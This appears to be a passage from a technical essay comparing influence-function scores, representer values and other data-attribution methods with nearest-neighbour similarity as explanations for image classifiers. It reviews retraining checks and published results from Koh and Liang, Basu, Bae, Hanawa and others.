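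This problem is smaller on MNIST because its digits are centred and similar in size. Pruthi and colleagues looked at a random sample of test digits and described TracIn's opponents as similar to them pixel by pixel, while the opponents chosen by representer values sometimes looked quite different. This fits Hanawa and colleagues' finding that the nearest MNIST image by pixel distance usually belonged to the class the model predicted for the test image. On CIFAR-10 this was true only about a quarter of the time, so images that are close in pixels often show different kinds of object.

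The pictures of castles, bulldogs and samosas come without pixel distances, so they don't show how often harmful images are also close in pixels. To check this for a particular classifier, one could take the ten most harmful images for each of several hundred test images and compare each one's pixel distance to the test image with the distances of the other training images that have its label. If pixel distance is unrelated to harm, about half of those other images will typically be closer to the test image than the harmful one is. A much smaller share would mean that harmful images tend to be close in pixels as well as in appearance. Images that recur in many lists would need to be analyzed separately, because their large gradients could hide any relation with distance.

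## Checking influence and neighbour rankings by retraining

Most of the comparisons so far rank training images by an influence score, which is only an estimate. If the estimate is wrong, a mismatch between influence and distance is weak evidence about which images mattered. Deleting the images at the top of each ranking and retraining is one way to check. Retraining usually confirms the scores when it adjusts a single layer, as in Koh and Liang's dog and fish experiment, but often does not when it adjusts every layer of a deep network.

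### How to run the check

Choose a test image and a number k, such as 20, and train the classifier on several versions of the training set:

- the full set
- the set without the k most helpful images by influence score
- the set without the k nearest images by pixel distance
- the set without the k nearest images by feature distance
- the set without k images picked at random

The check compares average test losses after training each version with several random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training images. The influence formula predicts that removing a group of images changes the test loss by −1/n times the sum of their scores. Another useful test is to remove the k most harmful images, which should lower the loss.

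The random deletions show how much the loss changes when the deleted images aren't chosen by a ranking. It helps to draw the random images from the same classes as the ranked ones. If the 20 most helpful images are all fish, deleting them also makes fish slightly rarer in the training set, and so does deleting 20 random fish images.

The number of seeds needed depends on the noise. Suppose the loss on one test image varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. With m runs for each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.2√(2/m). For an effect of 0.05 to be twice the standard error, m must be 128. Regularised logistic regression avoids this problem because it has a single best solution, which every run reaches if training continues for long enough.

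Deleting one image at a time can hide the importance of close neighbours, so it is better to delete a group. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) gives an example in which a model fits a curve to a set of points, and the curve passes exactly through a training point close to the test point. Deleting this point and refitting the model doesn't move the curve, because the neighbouring points hold it in place.

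### Koh and Liang's validation

Koh and Liang first checked their scores on a logistic regression model for all ten MNIST digits, with 55,000 training images. They picked a test image that the model misclassified and found the 500 training images with the largest scores in absolute value. They then retrained the model without each of these images in turn. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely.

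They also tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. This network breaks the assumptions behind the formula. It hadn't converged after 500,000 training steps, and they had to add damping to invert the Hessian. For each of the 100 most influential training images, they removed that image and trained for another 30,000 steps, starting from the same trained weights each time. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

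This is a good result for a difficult case, but it doesn't show that the scores put the top images in the right order. If the 100 images include both helpful and harmful ones, getting the sign right is enough for a high correlation. Suppose half of the true effects are positive and half negative, with sizes spread evenly between 1 and 2. A score that gave only the sign of each effect would have a correlation of 0.98 with them. The check also covers only images with large scores, so it can't reveal an influential image that the formula wrongly gave a small score.

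### Depth, width and weight decay

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) extended the check to many more networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They started with Iris, a small collection of flower measurements, and used networks small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. They compared the influence scores with the results of retraining using Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two lists and ignores the size of the gaps between values.

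Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.97 in a network with one hidden layer of five units. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making it deeper also lowered it considerably. Basu and colleagues link the effect of depth to the curvature of the loss, which grew as they added layers. The formula approximates the effect of deleting a training example from the slope and curvature at the trained weights, so it becomes less accurate when the loss bends sharply.

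On a small MNIST network like Koh and Liang's, the influence scores agreed well with retraining for the 100 most influential images, provided that the network used weight decay. The agreement was much worse for images at the 30th percentile of influence. In a plot of influence against distance, large scores are therefore more trustworthy than those in the middle. This makes the scores more reliable for identifying the most influential images than for showing that distant images have no influence.

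Larger networks did worse still. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the ordinary correlation between scores and retraining results was 0.95 for the small network and 0.24 for ResNet-50, both with weight decay. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50's correlation was 0.46. Weight decay didn't always help. For VGG13, a 13-layer network, the correlation on the CIFAR-10 image with the highest loss was 0.67 with weight decay and 0.79 without it.

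On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images, but the retraining was unreliable. Training the original network for two more passes through the data, with no image removed, changed the loss on one test image by 0.68. Removing one of the 1.2 million training images is unlikely to have nearly as large an effect. A low correlation at this scale could therefore come from poor scores, noisy retraining or both.

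### What the scores estimate instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence scores and retraining into five parts:

| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Full retraining begins from fresh weights, while the formula describes a small move from the finished ones. A neural network has many good solutions, so the two can end far apart. |
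| Proximity gap | Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the finished weights, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty. |
| Non-convergence gap | Most networks stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so training without an image also changes the model simply by training it for longer. |
| Linearisation error | The formula replaces the model's true response to a deletion with a straight-line approximation. |
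| Solver error | Computing the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient exactly takes too long, so programs approximate it. |

To measure each part, they trained networks on a series of objectives that lead step by step from full retraining to the influence formula, and recorded how much the networks' outputs changed at each step. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the mismatch in every neural network they tried. Linearisation and solver error were usually at least ten times smaller.

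So the formula is fairly accurate, but it answers a different question from leave-one-out retraining. Bae and colleagues call the quantity that it does estimate the proximal Bregman response function. For a training image z, this gives the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ D(θ, θₛ; zᵢ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

where θₛ are the weights at the end of training. D measures how far the predictions on a training image move away from those of the trained network. For the usual classification loss, keeping D small is equivalent to training on the network's own predicted probabilities instead of the true labels. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the weights near θₛ, with λ as the damping constant.

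The influence score estimates how much the loss on the test image changes when the trained network gets slightly worse on one training image while changing as little as possible elsewhere. As a reader commented under the forum post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, this differs from deletion because learning an image and then unlearning it isn't the same as never having trained on it.

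For logistic regression, influence scores had a correlation of 0.999 with leave-one-out retraining. For a network with two hidden layers, their correlation was 0.03 with retraining but 0.97 with the new quantity. Across five networks on MNIST, their correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch, and from 0.81 to 0.99 with the new quantity.

These correlations are much lower than Koh and Liang's 0.86, but the tests differed. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 randomly chosen training images for each network, while Koh and Liang deleted the 100 with the largest scores. Most random images have tiny effects, which retraining noise can easily hide. With only 20 deletions, correlations of 0.2 or 0.3 also occur quite often by chance. The results are strong evidence that the scores don't predict the effect of deleting a typical image, but weaker evidence about the few images with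 the largest scores.

Like Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found that weight decay improves the match. They disagree about depth, having found no strong relationship between it and any of the five parts. They also found that linearisation error rises sharply as the share of deleted images grows, so adding up scores becomes less reliable for large groups.

The scores can be useful even when they fail to predict retraining. The forum post describes a test by Bae and colleagues in which 10% of MNIST labels were wrong. The 10% of training images with the most influence on their own loss contained about 60% of the wrong labels, while a random 10% of images would be expected to contain only 10% of them. However, this ranking depends only on gradient length, so its success at finding wrong labels doesn't show that the scores identify the right training images for a particular test image.

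### Test images with no usable scores

Over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images in Yeh and colleagues' study have no influence ranking to check, because their influence scores are all zero, as described earlier. Yeh and colleagues attribute these zeros to a loss that is almost flat around the test image.

This matters when choosing test images for a retraining check. Koh and Liang validated on misclassified images, and Basu and colleagues relied heavily on high-loss images. Both choices avoid the problem, but most predictions that people want explained are correct and often confident. For these, it makes more sense to measure influence on the network's output for the correct class before it is converted to a probability.

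### Whether the dog and fish result holds

Few of these objections apply to the dog and fish comparison. Koh and Liang trained only Inception's top layer, so the effects of depth and width that Basu and colleagues measured don't arise in the same way. With a penalty on large weights, the top layer has one best solution, so there is no warm-start gap. There is also no non-convergence gap if training continues until it reaches that solution.

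Linearisation error could still matter, since Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the score can underestimate the effect of removing an image. Such an underestimate changes the estimated size of the effect but not its sign, so dog images estimated to help the model recognise a fish would still help.

The training attacks on the same network give some indirect support for the influence formula. Koh and Liang used the formula's derivative to choose tiny changes to the training photographs, and many predictions reversed after retraining. This would be unlikely if the formula were badly wrong for this model.

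Influence estimates for the SVM are similarly reliable, since its training problem also has a single best solution. Koh and Liang's retraining check used a linear SVM instead of the RBF one, but influence fades with distance mainly because of the RBF kernel.

One could test this directly by deleting each photograph in turn, refitting the logistic regression, and comparing the true leave-one-out ranking with the ranking by pixel distance. Each refit is quick with 1,800 photographs. Measuring a photograph's effect on the frozen layers as well would require retraining the whole of Inception.

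The objections are much more serious for influence scores from networks in which every layer was trained. Even there, inaccurate scores can't fully explain the mismatch between influence and distance. Hanawa and colleagues found that with logistic regression on MNIST, too, the most influential image often had the wrong class, and influence scores for logistic regression usually match retraining well.

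### Removing nearest neighbours and influential images

Yadav and Chaudhuri ran a removal experiment on both rankings. For each of 500 test images, they deleted the 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 nearest training images and retrained the network from scratch. They measured distance between last-layer features, because the nearest neighbour's label matched the network's prediction most often in that layer. For 100 test images, they deleted the same numbers of most influential images instead. They then counted how often the predicted label changed:

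| Images removed | CIFAR-10, nearest | CIFAR-10, influential | MNIST, nearest | MNIST, influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 23% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 5 | 23.2% | 19% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 10 | 22.8% | 22% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 15 | 23.4% | 19% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 20 | 19.5% | 21% | 0.8% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, about a fifth of the predictions changed after retraining, whether the removed images were chosen by influence or by closeness to the test image. Removing 20 images had no more effect than removing one. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images hold enough information to make up for the missing ones.

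That could explain why larger deletions had no larger effect, but it makes the changes after a single deletion harder to understand. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and deleting one of them is unlikely to reverse a fifth of all predictions. Retraining noise is a more likely cause. Two runs that each misclassify 12% of the test images can disagree on as many as 24% of them, even if they trained on identical data. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no runs with randomly chosen deletions, so we can't tell how many labels would have changed anyway.

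The changes in loss also suggest noise. On CIFAR-10, the average test loss fell by 0.41 after retraining without the single nearest image, and the loss fell for about 70% of the test images. If the nearest images were helpful, deleting them should have raised the loss. Retraining without the most influential image gave a similar drop of 0.43. One possible reason is that the original network happened to have an unusually high test loss, in which case almost any retrained network would look better.

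On MNIST, removing the nearest image raised the average loss by 0.009, and removing the nearest 20 raised it by 0.034. Increases are expected, but a few test images with very large changes dominate the averages. The figure for 20 images has a standard error of about 0.024, so it is hard to distinguish from zero.

The comparison is also biased against influence. To save time, Yadav and Chaudhuri searched for influential images in a random sample of only 1,000 training images, but searched the whole training set for neighbours. On CIFAR-10, the most influential training image had a 2% chance of being in the sample. The most influential image in the sample would typically rank about 50th in the full set, and the 20th most influential about 1,000th. They also froze every layer except the last in the influence runs, so the two experiments differed in how the networks were trained as well as in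 which images were removed.

Yadav and Chaudhuri suspect that the small sample explains why the two rankings had such similar effects, and they call for a test on the full training set. The experiment can't separate the effect of either ranking from the effect of retraining, so it doesn't show that nearest neighbours and influential images matter equally.

### Retraining on many random subsets

Another approach is to train many models on random parts of the training set, so that each model tests thousands of deletions at once. Feldman and Zhang used this approach in 2020 to estimate influence without gradients. Their estimate is the difference between two probabilities:

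P(correct on the test image | z in the subset) − P(correct on the test image | z not in the subset)

The estimate is positive for a helpful training image. It measures real changes in the models' behaviour, but it takes many models to average out the noise. Suppose we train 2,000 models, each on a random half of the data, and 80% of them classify the test image correctly. The estimate for one training image then has a standard error of about 0.018. Among 50,000 training images, the largest estimate from chance alone would be roughly four standard errors, or about 0.075. An image stands out clearly only if it changes the probability of a correct answer by more than that.

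Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, use the same kind of data in a regression. They predict a model's output on one test image from the list of training images in its subset:

output ≈ w₀ + Σ wᵢ · (1 if image i is in the subset, otherwise 0)

The weight wᵢ then serves as the influence of image i. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* reports that methods that rely on retraining can take tens of thousands of training runs. TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, needs less computation. It compresses each image's gradient by random projection, then treats the network as a linear model with the compressed gradients as its inputs.

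The linear datamodeling score tests how well any of these methods predicts the results of retraining. It takes four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, for example 64 subsets that each hold half of the images.
2. Train one or more models on each subset and record their average output or loss on the test image.
3. For each subset, add up the scores that the method gives to the images in it.
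4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between these sums and the recorded results, and average it over many test images.

A score of 1 means the method puts all the subsets in the right order, and 0 means it does no better than chance. For example, suppose a method ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 by predicted loss, and the true order is 2, 1, 3, 4. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2/(4 × 15) = 0.8.

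Nearest-neighbour methods can be evaluated with the same test, using similarity to the test image as the score. For a classifier, this puts plain similarity at a disadvantage, because a similar image with a different label gets a high score even though it probably harms the prediction. A fairer version would give such images a negative score. The test also rewards a method for getting thousands of small scores roughly right, so a method can do well without identifying the single most influential image. Deleting the top k images is a better test of whether a method can identify it.

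Recent results for image generators show that influence methods don't always beat similarity. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* reports linear datamodeling scores, as percentages, for a generator trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on held-out images. Pixel similarity scored 2.7, and similarity between features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, scored 3.4. TracIn scored 1.0 and TRAK 2.9, while D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for these generators, scored 14.7. The paper's own method, which compares small patches of pixels and never uses the generator, scored 11.8. In a removal test on a smaller dataset, deleting the top 1,000 training images by patch similarity changed the regenerated pictures more than deleting D-TRAK's top 1,000, with median pixel distances of 8.4 and 7.7. *FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) combines image features with facts about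 artists and styles, and reports a higher score than standard similarity methods but a lower one than the best gradient methods. Pixel distance can therefore be more informative when it compares parts of images instead of whole ones. A classifier could give a different ranking, because class labels can make a lookalike harmful and these generators have none.

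## What nearest neighbours can say about a model's reasoning

Explanation tools often display a few training images beside a prediction. A viewer can take such an image as the answer to any of three questions:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Which training images resemble the test image? | Measure a distance between pixels or between a layer's features |
| Which training images changed the prediction by being in the training set? | Retrain without them, or estimate the effect with an influence score |
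| Does the model compute its answer by comparing the test image with training images? | Read the steps of the program that makes the prediction |

Whether a training image resembles the test image, whether the model uses it, and whether it changes the label are separate questions. Suppose a five-nearest-neighbour classifier is given a test image of a fish, and the six nearest training images all show fish. If we delete the nearest one, the sixth joins the vote and all five votes are still for "fish". The deleted image resembled the test image and was used in the computation, but removing it didn't change the label.

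The dog photographs that helped Inception recognise a fish are the reverse case. When the network labels a fish, it applies weights fixed during training and doesn't look up any dog photographs. Erasing all 1,800 training photographs after training would leave its predictions unchanged, but the five-neighbour classifier would stop working. Each dog photograph affects the predictions through the weights, which would have been slightly different without it.

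Pixel distance measures only how closely images resemble each other, because it doesn't involve the model. Hanawa and colleagues showed this with a randomisation test. They used each measure to rank the training images for a trained network, then for the same kind of network with random weights, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Pixel distance failed because it gave the same ranking both times, a correlation of 1. Influence scores and distance in the last hidden layer passed, with correlations close to zero. Distance over all hidden layers failed, with a correlation above 0.7 on some datasets. Passing the test shows that a ranking depends on the model, but not that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

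### A network's output as a sum over training images

There is a serious case for treating neighbours as part of a network's reasoning anyway. It rests on the representer theorem of Yeh and colleagues, which helped to explain the SVM's output earlier. If fᵢ stands for the features of training image i, the network's output for a test image is

output = Σ αᵢ (fᵢ · f_test), where αᵢ = −(1/2λn) × (loss slope at image i)

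The theorem requires only that the last layer computes weighted sums of the features, that its weights have the penalty λ‖Θ‖², and that training reaches a point where the gradient is zero. This doesn't have to be the point where the loss is lowest, and the earlier layers can be of any kind and number. With several classes, each training image has a separate α for each class.

So one could replace the last layer with the stored features and α values of all the training images, and compute every prediction by comparing the test image with each of them. The outputs would be identical in exact arithmetic, so it seems reasonable to call the network a comparison with its training images, even though it doesn't make the comparisons one by one.

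Many networks don't meet the conditions, so Yeh and colleagues also give a method for networks that are already trained. They keep the features and train a new last layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the original network's outputs. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 this took less than a minute, and the correlation between the copy's output probabilities and the original's was almost 1. However, the refit changes what α means. It depends on the gap between the original's probabilities and the copy's, so a training image's label affects α only through its earlier effect on the original network.

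In 2023, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, extended the idea to other kinds of similarity. They list properties that a training image's contribution to a prediction should have:

- It changes smoothly as the test image changes.
- An image that contributes nothing to its own prediction contributes nothing to any other.
- If two images each contribute to their own predictions, and one contributes nothing to the other's, the reverse is also true.
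- Around any cycle of training images, the product of the contributions is the same in both directions.

With one more technical condition, they prove that only one form has all these properties:

contribution of image i = αᵢ K(xᵢ, x_test)

The weight αᵢ doesn't depend on the test image, and K is a kernel, a similarity that behaves like an inner product. Yeh and colleagues' theorem uses the inner product of last-layer features as K. Influence scores also have this form if they measure the effect on the output instead of the loss. K is then the inner product of output gradients with H⁻¹ between them, and αᵢ is minus the slope of the loss at the training image. TracIn adds up such products over several checkpoints, with a different K at each.

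The listed properties describe a useful family of explanations, but they exclude some real effects, so a sound measure of influence need not be a weight times a similarity. Take a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point, with fish at positions 0 and 1 on a line and a dog at 2.5. Deleting the fish at 1 doesn't change the label at 1, because the fish at 0 is then the nearest point. But it changes the label at 1.6 from "fish" to "dog". The second property rules out this kind of effect, where deleting a training point changes a label elsewhere but not its own.

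Tsai and colleagues treat the requirement that contributions add up to the output as a separate property. The contributions add up exactly only if the network's output function is a weighted sum of kernel values for the training images. Otherwise, one can only find the closest weighted sum.

Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same function, which weakens the case for reading the sum as the network's reasoning. If two training images have identical features, we can move weight from one to the other without changing any prediction. With 50,000 training images and 2,048 features, there are at least 47,952 independent ways to change the weights without changing any output. Yeh and colleagues' formula picks one set by tying each weight to a loss slope, but the network's outputs alone don't determine how much credit each image deserves.

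The choice of K matters in practice too. Tsai and colleagues removed up to 10% of the training images, starting with those that most lowered a network's score for a test image, and measured how much the score rose. They used two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and calculated α in the same way for each kernel:

| Kernel | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer features | 3.44 | 2.26 |
| Output gradients, all layers | 3.52 | 3.26 |
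| Output gradients with H⁻¹ | 3.66 | 3.46 |
| Random choice of images | −0.50 | 0.14 |

On CIFAR-10, similarity between last-layer features was clearly worse at finding the images whose removal mattered. The differences on MNIST were within the margin of error.

### Why the sum isn't a vote among neighbours

Even if we accept the representer sum as a description of the network, it is very different from a nearest-neighbour vote. A vote counts a few close images equally and ignores the rest, whereas the sum includes every training image. Each image's weight depends on how badly the model fits it and can be negative, and the sum uses learned features to measure similarity.

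Many distant images can therefore outweigh a near one. Suppose a positive output means "fish" and a negative one "dog", and take these illustrative numbers:

| Training images | Similarity to test image | Weight | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fish | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.45 |
| 300 dogs | 0.1 each | −0.02 each | −0.60 |

The nearest neighbour is a fish, but the output is −0.15, so the model classifies the test image as a dog. Each dog has less than 1% of the fish's effect, so a display of the top few contributions would show the fish first and would not explain the classification.

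The sum and the influence scores also differ for dogs. By influence score, some of the most helpful training images were dogs, but in the sum, every dog's contribution to the "fish" output is negative or zero if Inception's top layer meets the theorem's conditions. This is because a training dog's weight for "fish" is always negative in a two-class model with logistic loss, and Inception's features are never negative.

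Both results can be correct, because the representer sum describes the finished model with its weights fixed, while influence also includes how the other images' weights would change without the dog. In the earlier two-pixel example, H⁻¹ turned a positive inner product into a negative one. If one image is a training dog and the other a test fish, the dog's term counts against "fish", even though training on the dog made "fish" more likely. Representer values alone would not show that the dog helped.

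Of the models in this comparison, the SVM with an RBF kernel is the closest to neighbour voting, and Koh and Liang describe it as a soft nearest neighbour function. Its kernel value falls so fast with pixel distance that even large numbers of distant images usually contribute very little in total. If each of the 300 dogs had a kernel value of 0.0001 instead of 0.1, together they would contribute −0.0006 and the fish would determine the answer.

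An RBF SVM also normally makes predictions by comparing the test image with training images. It stores the training images with non-zero weights, called support vectors, and calculates a kernel value between the test image and each of them. But training images with a margin above 1 have zero weight under the hinge loss, so the nearest neighbour may take no part in the prediction.

### Neighbours from a trained network

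*Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* (Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues, 1999) proposed using a trained model as a distance metric to find the training cases most similar to the one that needs explaining. The method was meant for neural networks and decision trees, with medicine as the main application. For a neural network, according to Poché and colleagues, this means measuring the Euclidean distance between features from the last hidden layer.

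This measure of similarity depends on the model, unlike pixel distance. But the search is separate from the prediction, and the network would give the same answer without it.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, make the search part of the classifier. Their method works as follows:

1. Pass the test image through a trained network and record the output of every layer.
2. At each layer, find the training images whose outputs are closest to the test image's.
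3. For each possible label, count the neighbours that have a different label. This count measures how poorly the training data support that label.
4. Use conformal prediction, a statistical framework for measuring confidence, to turn the counts into a prediction with a credibility score.

Suppose the search finds ten neighbours at each of three layers, and 28 of the 30 are pandas and the other two are school buses. The count against "panda" is then 2 and the count against "school bus" is 28, so the data support "panda" well.

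Comparing an image's neighbours across layers can reveal that someone has altered it to fool the network. If an altered image of a panda has pandas as neighbours in the early layers and school buses in the later ones, the disagreement lowers the credibility of the answer. Papernot and McDaniel also tested geometrically transformed images and images of classes absent from the training data. Credibility was below 10% for these, while the ordinary network's confidence was 20% to 50%.

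This hybrid classifier uses the neighbours to compute its answer, so Papernot and McDaniel can fairly call it more interpretable by design. But the neighbours explain the hybrid's answer, which may differ from the ordinary network's.

Nearest neighbours also don't show how much a training image influenced the model. Deleting an image from the stored collection removes it from the vote, but the layers were still trained on it. Retraining without it would also change the layers, and possibly the whole set of neighbours.

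In the randomisation test, distance over all hidden layers sometimes ranked images in much the same order before and after training. The hybrid searches each layer separately, so the test doesn't show that it has the same fault, but its early-layer neighbours could still depend more on the images themselves than on what the network learned.

### Whether a dog can explain the label "fish"

Hanawa and colleagues study explanations of the form "the model labels this image 'cat' because similar training images were also cats." They call it nonsensical to explain the label "cat" with a training image of a dog, and explaining "fish" with a dog would fail their class test in the same way.

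Hanawa and colleagues base this standard on how users are likely to react. They cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people tend to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make errors. Hanawa and colleagues argue that a user who sees an illogical explanation will think the model has made an error, even if the prediction is right, and will eventually ignore the model. This seems likely, but it extends a finding about wrong predictions to illogical explanations, and their own tests involve no users.

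They also want the training image to match at a finer level. A picture of a frog might be an acceptable reason for classifying a cat as an animal if the user is thinking of eyes. But not every user will group frogs with cats, so an explanation meant to convince everyone has to show another cat.

Koh and Liang ask how the prediction would have changed without a given training image. Their finding that a dog image helped is therefore about training, and its truth doesn't depend on whether a user finds the image convincing. The SVM and the network both labelled the fish correctly but relied on the training data in different ways, and the dog is part of the evidence for this.

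Their hospital example shows why a developer might want such findings. They first looked for the cause of the model's mistakes in its coefficients, but 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the feature that marks a patient as a child. The influence scores, by contrast, singled out the four children in the training data, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

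Plausibility matters when a display has to help someone decide whether to accept a prediction, but a developer who wants to change the model by changing its data needs to know what deleting or relabelling an image would do. For that developer, filtering the list by class can remove the most useful images. The four photographs behind the low antelope scores had labels such as "zebra" and "elephant", so the class test would reject all of them as explanations for the label "deer".

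Plausibility is also weak evidence about a model. Suppose a program picks training images at random from the class the model predicts, with a fresh draw for each model. It would pass both the class test and the randomisation test, although its choices have nothing to do with how the model works. It would do badly on the finer test with merged classes, but Hanawa and colleagues present all three tests only as minimal requirements.

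The disagreement is limited, because Hanawa and colleagues apply their tests only to explanations by similarity and say that other kinds of explanation need other measures. The explanation "this is a fish because a similar image was a dog" fails because the network represents the dog very differently from the fish. But the model might still have been slightly less sure of "fish" if it had not been trained on the dog. The mistake is to present the dog as a similar image when it was chosen for its influence.

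### What user studies add

Studies with users mostly support showing similar examples. Poché and colleagues survey some of these studies, and Hanawa and colleagues cite another, a 2003 evaluation in which people had more confidence in predictions when they saw similar cases than when they saw the features that contributed. More confidence is good if the prediction is right and the neighbours have something to do with it. If neither is true, users will trust an answer they should have questioned.

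People can also misunderstand why a model treats two images as similar. In an example from Poché and colleagues, two objects are both red and round, and a person may assume that the colour matters when the model relies on the shape. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, report shortcomings in simply supplying the nearest neighbour. They warn that users may not see why a case is relevant, and recommend choosing cases for their usefulness as explanations.

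Ross (2018) writes in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that nearest neighbours can seem natural but mislead people when the distance measure doesn't match human intuition. Ross adds that influence functions can reveal sensitivities that are otherwise very hard to detect, but that outliers affect them so strongly that the explanations can be inscrutable.

A study of confidence can't show whether people understand the model better. A more useful experiment would show one group nearest neighbours and another group influential images, then ask both to predict how the model will label new images, or how its answers will change after someone deletes part of the training data. The group shown neighbours might well do better on the first task, and the group shown influential images on the second.

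### What a practitioner may claim

The caption beside a training image should match the way the practitioner chose it:

| Images on display | A claim the evidence supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest in pixels | These training images have the most similar pixel values. | Everything about the model |
| Nearest in last-layer features | The network represents these training images most like the test image. | Whether they affected the prediction |
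| Largest representer values | These images contribute most to a sum that reproduces the network's output. | What would happen without them |
| Most helpful by influence score | By estimate, the test loss would rise most without one of these images. | Whether they resemble the test image |
| Neighbours in a voting classifier | The classifier used these images to choose the label. | Which images shaped the features |

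The claim about influence is reasonable when training adjusted only one layer. If training adjusted every layer, then unless retraining confirms the effect of deleting this training image, it is safer to claim only that making the finished network slightly worse on the image is estimated to raise the test loss.

The caption for nearest neighbours should name the layer and the distance. Showing the model's prediction for each neighbour as well as its label also helps. Poché and colleagues point out that a similar example confuses users if the model gives it a different answer. They also warn that when the training data are sparse, even the closest case may be far away. A practitioner can check for this by comparing that case's distance from the test image with the usual distance between a training image and its own nearest neighbour.

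Someone who shows both neighbours and influential images should keep them in separate lists. An image's appearance in both lists is evidence that the network represents it much like the test image and that training on it probably helped the prediction. This isn't evidence that the network chose the label by comparing the two images.
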